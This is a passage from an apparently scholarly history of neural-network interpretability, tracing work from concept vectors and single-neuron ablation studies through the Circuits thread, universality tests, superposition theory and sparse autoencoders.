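They also tested the concept scores in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. To see whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. The concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect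 its output. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A concept vector can reflect anything its examples have in common. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. They also did not compare their vectors with the best single neuron for each concept, so their success does not show that directions are better than single neurons.

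They cited Szegedy and colleagues, Bau and colleagues and others as support for treating a concept as a direction, so the earlier findings influenced the design of this tool. The word "feature" had little influence on it. Their paper usually uses "feature" for an input such as a pixel and "concept" for what they look for inside the network, so they could build a tool for finding directions without redefining "feature".

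### Whether selective neurons matter

A neuron can respond to one kind of picture and still contribute little to the network's answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure adapted from research on brain cells:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

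Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In a larger network trained on photographs, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

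Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones as the researchers removed neurons.

Despite the paper's title, most of this evidence concerns neurons. Morcos and colleagues defined a "single direction" as a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons, but they removed only neurons. They tested other directions by adding random noise to the whole layer, which does not show what happens when a network loses a particular meaningful direction. They measured selectivity for whole classes and noted that the result might not hold for simpler features.

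They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations, made neurons less selective. This agrees with Network Dissection, where Bau and colleagues had found that the technique reduced the number of concept detectors. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, so a network evidently does not need selective neurons to perform well.

Removing one neuron at a time can give misleading results if other neurons carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews several follow-up studies. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the earlier result for single neurons, but when they removed many together, selectivity seemed mildly useful. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing neurons selective for linguistic properties reduced language networks' performance more than removing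 less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Sentiment could be read from that neuron alone, and changing it was enough to change what the network wrote, but other neurons could largely replace it.

Even removing many neurons from a trained network shows only what it depends on, not what it had to learn. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks mostly performed as well with less selectivity, and some performed better.

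### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that Mollon's objection about untried stimuli applies to language models too. They searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

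To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether these were top sentences or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set:

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

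This experiment is close to the one from 2013, but it adds the random selection that the earlier one lacked. The top sentences did have something in common, and random directions did as well as neurons. But the pattern usually changed with the source of the sentences. Across four sources, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and sentences from each of the four sources occupy their own region, so a simple classifier could tell the sources apart. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. The same may be true of the pictures in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed, since some annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

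The tie between neurons and random directions is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks, because the "neurons" tested were entries of BERT's final running state, where the axes have little special role, and not the neurons inside its MLPs. Some of the patterns were also real. For about 2 percent of pairs of a neuron and a word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's axis in all four sources.

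Researchers now apply similar labels to the latents of sparse autoencoders. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that these labels are also based entirely on the text that activates a latent, not on what the latent does in the model.

### The missing controls

Leavitt and Morcos saw a common fault behind such results. Researchers found a neuron with a striking set of pictures, felt that they understood it, and did not state what finding would prove them wrong. To show how a vague idea could become a testable one, they rewrote a single claim several times:

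| Strength | Claim | What it lacks or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an experiment, but no rival explanation |
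| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, but if directions matter more, removing a curve direction should do greater damage | Tests neurons against directions |

None of these experiments made the comparison in the last row. Bau and colleagues compared how well neurons and directions matched concepts, but not how they affected the output. Morcos and colleagues measured effects on the output, but removed only neurons. After 2017, a researcher could have used Kim and colleagues' method to learn a direction for curves and then removed it.

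Other controls took even less work. Testing a random direction takes one extra multiplication per picture, and showing people a random set of sentences takes almost no effort. Neither needed a new tool, so the habit of studying one neuron at a time probably explains part of the delay. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, had to assemble the labelled pictures before they could make their scored comparison.

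It is harder to attribute the focus on single neurons to the word "neuron". Leavitt and Morcos trace the practice of measuring selectivity to brain science, but some of the doubts about it came from there too. Morcos and colleagues cited studies in which groups of unselective brain cells together carried accurate information about a task. Convenience is at least as good an explanation, since a network's neurons come as a ready-made list, while researchers have to find directions themselves.

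Later work has only partly met Leavitt and Morcos's standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic studies now state falsifiable hypotheses more often, but still lack a stable unit to make claims about. The criticism also did not end research on single neurons. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) defended the approach for networks that classify or generate images, but acknowledged that it works only if training happens to produce neurons that people can interpret.

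## Features and circuits become a research programme, 2020 to 2021

By 2020, several studies had cast doubt on single neurons as a guide to what a network represents. A team at OpenAI responded by looking at them more closely. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported on thousands of hours spent with the neurons and weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. The essay opened a series of articles called the Circuits thread in the online journal Distill. It made three claims:

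1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong. They offered their claims both as "empirical claims" about networks and as "normative claims" about how it is useful to understand them. Experiments can refute the empirical claims, but the normative ones are harder to refute, because advice on where to look can be useful even when the claim behind it is only partly true.

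### What the words meant in 2020

The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which is any rule that turns an input into a single number. In the essay, features are directions, and often single neurons. Every neuron is a feature under the glossary's definition, even one that responds to nothing a person could name. A "meaningful feature" is one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Experiments could therefore test only one part of the first claim, that features are typically meaningful, and the word "typically" allowed for many exceptions.

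A circuit is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and its edges join nodes in adjacent layers. Between two neurons, the strength of the edge is simply the weight. Between a direction n₁ in one layer and a direction n₂ in the next, it is

$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

where W is the table of weights between the two layers. The formula adds up those weights, each multiplied by the entries for its two neurons in n₁ and n₂.

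A single neuron also counts as a direction, so the team could define features as directions and keep studying neurons. Nearly all their examples were neurons, and research practice changed to match the definition only some years later.

### Ten neurons for curves

One layer of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

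| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible | The image fills with curves |
| Collect photographs that activate the neuron | Strong activations come from curves at the right angle, moderate ones from imperfect curves |
| Draw artificial curves | The neuron responds only near its preferred angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
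| Rotate the photographs | As one neuron falls silent, the next becomes active |
| Read the incoming weights | They spell out a method for detecting curves |
| Find the later neurons that use it | They detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Set the weights of new neurons by hand | The copies behave much like the originals |

The first test partly answers Mollon's objection about untried stimuli, because the search can reach images that no experimenter would think of. But it finds only what excites a neuron most, so it could miss a weaker response to something else. *Curve Detectors*, a longer article in the thread, therefore examined one of the ten neurons across its whole range of activation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Strong activations matched his "curve" labels well, but they were rare. The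 neuron was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from images he had not labelled as curves.

The team argued that weak activations matter less, and so weighted each activation by its size. If 90 images activate a neuron at level 1 and 10 images activate it at level 100, the weak activations come from 90 percent of the images but make up only about 8 percent of the weighted total. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the activity of the neuron the team studied.

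The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. To support this, they made pictures of what had activated the neuron in each image, and these often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The pictures are not independent evidence, because they are built from the neurons one layer earlier, which include simpler curve detectors. If those neurons responded to something that wasn't a curve, the pictures could still show one. The overall case is still strong, because the other tests don't share this weakness. For example, drawn curves, which nobody had to label, raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

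None of the seven tests compares the neurons with other directions, so they leave open the same question as the work of the 2010s. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features, including curves. The ten neurons detect curves, but they hold only part of the network's representation of them.

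### Dog heads and a car

The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a five by five grid, with the positive weights lying along a curve. At each point on that curve, a short piece of curve at a matching angle increases the later neuron's activation. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same points.

A larger circuit spanning four layers recognises dog heads. It has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other, and at the end they feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Some intermediate neurons respond to a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because a network could also recognise dogs from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

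There is less evidence for the dog-head circuit than for the curves. The team inferred it from the weights and planned to test it in a later article by editing them, but none of the nine articles that Distill lists for the thread is about dog heads.

The third example revealed a problem for the programme. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this "superposition" and suggested that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear together. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between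 them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Small algorithms, read by hand

A comparison with cell biology helped shape Olah and colleagues' idea of a good result. Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope included the first picture of a cell, and they changed science despite containing few measurements. The team used this example to answer the concern that interpretability was too qualitative. In their view, a careful description of one small part of a network was already a finding. Distill accordingly called short papers on single circuits or small families of features the "natural unit of publication".

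The other comparison was with reverse engineering, in which an engineer works out what a program does from its compiled machine code, without the source code. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens weights to the instructions in compiled code and neurons to its variables. An image that strongly activates a neuron then serves as the variable's name. If this comparison holds, the most convincing way to show that one understands part of a network is to rebuild it by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) did this with curve neurons, and the hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles roughly as the learned ones did.

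Only three of the nine articles studied a single family of neurons. Two were on curve neurons and one was on neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse detail. The rest covered methods, surveys and wider patterns. Those three set the standard for detail, but work at that level was slow. The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons and spent months. At three months for every ten neurons, InceptionV1 would take one team 250 years. *Curve Detectors* responds that researchers can usually grasp a family's main function at a glance, and that the team spent those months studying finer structure.

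Reading weights by hand could also mislead. To link neurons two layers apart, the team often multiplied the weights along each path, added the results and ignored the ReLU in between. *Visualizing Weights* describes where this fails. Some neurons detect a boundary whichever side has the finer detail. Fine detail on the left might add 1 through one intermediate neuron and subtract 1 through another, so the sum is 0 and the detail appears to have no effect. In the network, ReLU holds the inhibited neuron at zero, so the total is 1.

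The reason Olah and colleagues gave for this way of working is fairly good evidence that the concept of a circuit shaped it. They argued in the essay that claims about a whole network are hard to make precise, whereas someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes. The choice of network also helped. In an image network, the weights between two neurons form a small grid that a person can view as a picture, so reading them by hand is an obvious thing to try.

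The third claim matters more in the comparison with cell biology than in the one with engineering. An engineer can take one program apart without caring whether others resemble it, but cell biology is worthwhile largely because species have so much in common. Olah and colleagues asked whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had different organelles. The thread mostly took the engineer's approach. The team had planned a third article on curve neurons, comparing them across models, but it is not among the thread's nine articles.

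### Universality before anyone tested it widely

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and detectors of fine and coarse detail, which they called high-low frequency detectors, in the same four image networks. They also explained that a simple correlation between neurons in two networks would not be enough, because different features can be active on much the same photographs, as with a detector of fur and a detector of dog bodies. A proper test would require identifying several features, finding them in many models, and showing that the same weights connect them.

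According to "Zoom In", if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to look up the features of each new model. If universality mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) came closest to the proper test within the thread. It found the detectors in four networks, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. It also examined how the detectors are built in three networks besides InceptionV1. Each had one group of neurons for fine detail and one for coarse detail, arranged on opposite sides. This supports universality for one simple circuit near the input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the claim to circuits in language models.

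### The same task, different algorithms

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) ran the first broad test of universality on fully worked-out circuits in *A Toy Model of Universality*, nearly three years after the essay. They distinguished two versions of the claim. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds only that they follow the same principles, which each model may implement differently.

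Their networks learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given shuffles a and b, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ to each shuffle so that multiplying matrices matches combining shuffles:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

There are several ways to do this. The "sign" version uses only 1 and −1, depending on whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it narrows the answer to half the possibilities. The "standard" version uses four-by-four matrices and tells every shuffle apart. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply such matrices and then score each possible answer c by

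$$\operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random starting points for each, and trained 50 more networks on the card shuffles. All the networks seemed to use this algorithm, but they differed in which versions of the matrices they learned, and how many. The researchers took this as support for weak universality and evidence against the strong form.

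Even the weak form of universality soon came into question. Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions as another team's and found a different algorithm, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Testing universality depends on interpreting each circuit correctly, and the two teams had interpreted the same kind of network differently.

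*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found two algorithms that networks use for the same task, addition that wraps around as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In both algorithms, the network places each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and doubling 2 gives the answer, 4. For some other pairs with the same sum on a clock, such as 7 and 9, the midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, but doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on a clock. Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on its design and training settings, and some networks learn both.

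McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles finding a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers meet one of these conditions, but only 10 meets both. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the sets overlap at the correct one. Networks fit a more abstract description more easily, so it is less significant that they all fit this one. But the theory also predicts that the number of distinct groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their experiments supported this.

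### The same training, different random starts

In language models the wait was longer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron i in one copy, they looked for the most similar neuron in each of the others across 100 million tokens, and subtracted the best match they could get after randomly rotating the other copy's neurons:

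$$\text{excess}_i = \text{average over copies of}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations, and ρ̄ is that correlation after the rotation. The excess was above 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model, about 1.3 percent, and for 4.16 percent of those in the small model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. The neurons that passed it usually had a clear meaning, such as "the previous token contains a comma". *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appear early in training, persist, and matter to the model's output.

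This result is strong evidence against universal neurons but much weaker evidence against universal features, because two models could share a direction without either having a neuron for it. The result also came late, and a lack of tools does not explain the last two or three years of the delay. The five copies dated from 2021, and researchers had used the same method, ordinary correlation, to compare networks since at least 2015 under the name "convergent learning". The slow testing of circuits is easier to explain, because researchers first had to work out the circuit in each network. In mid-2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* still called the universality of features "largely unexplored".

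Sparse autoencoders offered a way to compare directions, but their training also starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same language model with the same data. Only 30 percent of latents had a close match in the second run for Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports more agreement for small dictionaries, with 91.8 percent of directions matching at 512 entries, 87.0 percent at 4,096 and 54.5 percent at 32,768. A mismatch between the directions found in two models may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

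Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, avoided this problem by comparing which tokens each attention head draws on, which they could observe directly. They trained 26 small language model designs, most of them 50 times, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW instead made heads in the deeper models more alike across copies, with almost no change in performance. How universal a circuit looks can therefore depend on a training setting that few people would think to report.

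The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did, although Bali and colleagues measured it with a score that ignores rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the 2020 claim never specified how to measure universality, and proposes that two models have the same features if some rotation of one model's directions lines them up with the other's. Results from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m are consistent with this definition. Under it, a direction found in one model can't be expected to appear unchanged in another, but a researcher who knew the rotation could still translate it.

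### Other tasks and other brains

The essay claimed universality across tasks as well as models. One early study found that two tasks in GPT-2 shared 78 percent of the attention heads in their circuits, which seemed to support this claim. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Two tasks can evidently use the same head without sharing an algorithm.

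Olah and colleagues also wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks revealed a feature that biologists only later found in brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported a near match in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded cells in the visual cortex, and trained a network to predict each cell's response. They then used the network to design a set of images for each cell that differed from one another as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it. When the mice saw these images, the cells responded on average at 75 percent of the level for their single best image.

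Many cells had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to any patch of a certain texture, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In 76.5 percent of the cells analysed, the texture part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, though the 2021 article does not describe one part of those detectors as more tolerant than the other. The two lines of work were not fully independent, since Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's co-authors, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team before the essay appeared. But the search did not assume that such cells existed, and the cells responded in living animals, so this is better evidence than the four image networks of 2020.

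## "Feature" redefined by superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues encountered superposition as a complication in their car circuit. Two years later, Olah and others at the AI company Anthropic developed a theory of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, and they needed a definition of "feature" to count them.

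### Three definitions of a feature

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) considered three definitions of "feature" and found a fault in each. One counted any function of the input as a feature, much as the 2020 glossary had. This is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car", rather than a feature itself.

Another possible definition counted only properties that people can understand. This fit the examples that had inspired the term, such as curves and floppy ears. But Elhage and colleagues also wanted "feature" to cover a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, if AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, came to rely on it.

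Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with a third definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this is "slightly circular". It is also hard to apply. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts would have to train larger networks to see whether each gets its own neuron. If neither did, the networks might still be too small. Elhage and colleagues were not very attached to the definition and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

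### How superposition works

Take a layer with two neurons and three features. Give each feature a direction of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$d_1=(1,\,0)\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The layer's state is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, the network takes the state's value along that feature's direction. Each direction has a value of 1 along itself and −0.5 along the other two, so every active feature disturbs the readings of the others:

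| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the readings are exact. When two are active, each one's reading is half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out in the layer and all three readings are zero.

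Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one of the others is also active about 10 percent of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, that rises to 75 percent. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning ones that are rarely active.

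The network gains one extra feature in a plane, but it can gain far more in a wide layer. A layer with n neurons can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

### Networks with ready-made features

To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that squeeze a long list of numbers x into a shorter one and then try to rebuild it:

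$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Each entry of x is one feature. It is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the network. Training penalises errors in the network's reconstruction of x, with larger penalties for features that the researchers marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on S, the probability that a feature was absent. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively, by about 0.31, which ReLU alone does not remove. The network learned a negative bias b that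 pushed these readings below zero, so that ReLU set them to zero. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

In larger networks, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model.

The experiments show that superposition can happen, and under what conditions. They can't show that a language model has features of this kind, because the researchers supplied the features themselves. Elhage and colleagues explain that they had to do this because they had no "ground truth" for the features of real data. Even in the toy model, knowing the features in advance affects how many the researchers count. When two features were always active together and the network lacked room for both, it stored a single direction halfway between them. The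 researchers count that direction as two merged features, but someone who saw only the trained network would have no reason to count more than one.

### An observation and one explanation of it

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they exist. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must take part in several features. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents dogs by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and cars by (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both dogs and cars, but the layer has only two features for its two neurons, and rotating the axes would separate the features completely.

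Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, came across another route to polysemantic neurons. They had hoped to train language models that had no superposition, and went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings. To explain this, they imagined a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. They compared two uses of the neuron by the standard training loss for language models, which is lower when predictions are better:

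- If the neuron is active only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it is active for A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though it has nothing to be in superposition with. Elhage and colleagues had listed three ways forward: build networks without superposition, extract the features from ordinary networks afterwards, or combine the two. Because of this result, Bricken and colleagues, from the same group, gave up on the first.

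### The linear representation hypothesis

Extracting features afterwards requires an assumption about how the network stores them. Elhage and colleagues divided the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that a network's activations can be broken down into features that a person could understand independently of one another. The other is that each feature has its own direction, so that the state x is a weighted sum:

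$$x = a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + a_3d_3 + \dots$$

Here each a measures how strongly a feature is present. A feature can depend on the input in a complicated way, but the step from features to activations has to be linear.

"Toy Models of Superposition" cited evidence that networks represent features as directions, including word-vector arithmetic and neurons that seem to have a clear meaning. It also gave reasons to expect this. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, but the network would need extra layers to decode anything more complicated.

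They added that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Soon afterwards, for example, Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the board game Othello and found no linear representation of which squares held black or white pieces. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation of which squares held the current player's pieces and which held the opponent's. Bricken and colleagues counted this as a success for the hypothesis. It was a discovery about that network, but the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if researchers may answer every failure by looking for a better description of the feature.

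Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave the hypothesis a formal version in 2023 that fixes the concept in advance. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Let γ be the vector that a language model uses to score a word as the next one. The concept has a linear representation if, for every such pair,

$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\, v \qquad (\alpha > 0)$$

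where v is the same for all pairs and only α varies. They proved that v then also works as a linear probe for the concept, and that under a suitable way of measuring angles it yields a direction for steering the model. This version can fail, which makes it easier to test. But it covers only concepts for which someone can supply the pairs. It leaves open whether everything in a network breaks down into directions, which is what a method for extracting all the features needs.

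The linear hypothesis has exceptions in networks trained under unusual conditions. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a neuron in a one-layer model that the team had forced to use very few neurons at once. The neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model used this difference in strength to predict "was" or "had" after the pronouns and "acy" after the "m". One direction thus carried two unrelated meanings, which the hypothesis does not allow.

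### How a sparse autoencoder works

If, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one could try to recover the list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made this argument explicitly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and noted that recovering the list is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning.

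This is unusually direct evidence that a concept shaped a tool, because the reason appears in a paper that introduced the tool. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) likewise call dictionary learning "the natural approach" for anyone who believes the linear and superposition hypotheses. But the tool did not depend on the new vocabulary. Other researchers had applied dictionary learning to word vectors since at least 2015, and Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer in 2021. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many of these papers anticipated superposition in different words. The 2022 paper seems to have led more people to think the method was worth pursuing. The method goes back to models of vision in which brain cells were the entries in the dictionary, whereas in interpretability neurons supply the data and researchers hope to find the entries.

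A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder calculates how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here x is the activation vector from the language model and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Training adjusts the encoder weights w, the directions d and the constants b and c. If every direction has length one, the loss to be minimised, averaged over the data, is

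$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs x. The second penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero. The experimenter chooses λ.

The two terms conflict. Suppose x lies 10 units along a latent's direction and nothing else is active. The loss is (10 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 10 − λ/2. With λ at 4, the latent's activation is 8 instead of 10, an error known as shrinkage. If x lies only 1.5 units along the direction, with λ still at 4, the loss is lowest at f = 0, so the latent stays inactive. A higher λ therefore gives shorter, more readable lists of active latents but loses more of the information in the network.

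The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives figures for autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

| λ | Latents active on an average token | Relative squared error in the rebuilt activations | Share of the language model's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 10% | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 16% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 25% | 84% |

Nothing in the equations determines which row gives the right account of the network.

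The penalty also influences what a latent represents. Suppose a network has one direction for the word "the" and another, at right angles, for texts about physics, and both are active at strength 1. Two separate latents would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "the" in physics texts, pointing halfway between them, can reconstruct the same state with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder lowers its penalty by merging the two directions, even though the network keeps them separate.

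### A dictionary for a one-layer model

Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and published interim results. According to Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues built on that work with a six-layer model. Cunningham's team trained autoencoders on the model's residual stream and on one of its MLP layers, and had a language model write and score explanations of the latents. They found the latents substantially easier to interpret than neurons.

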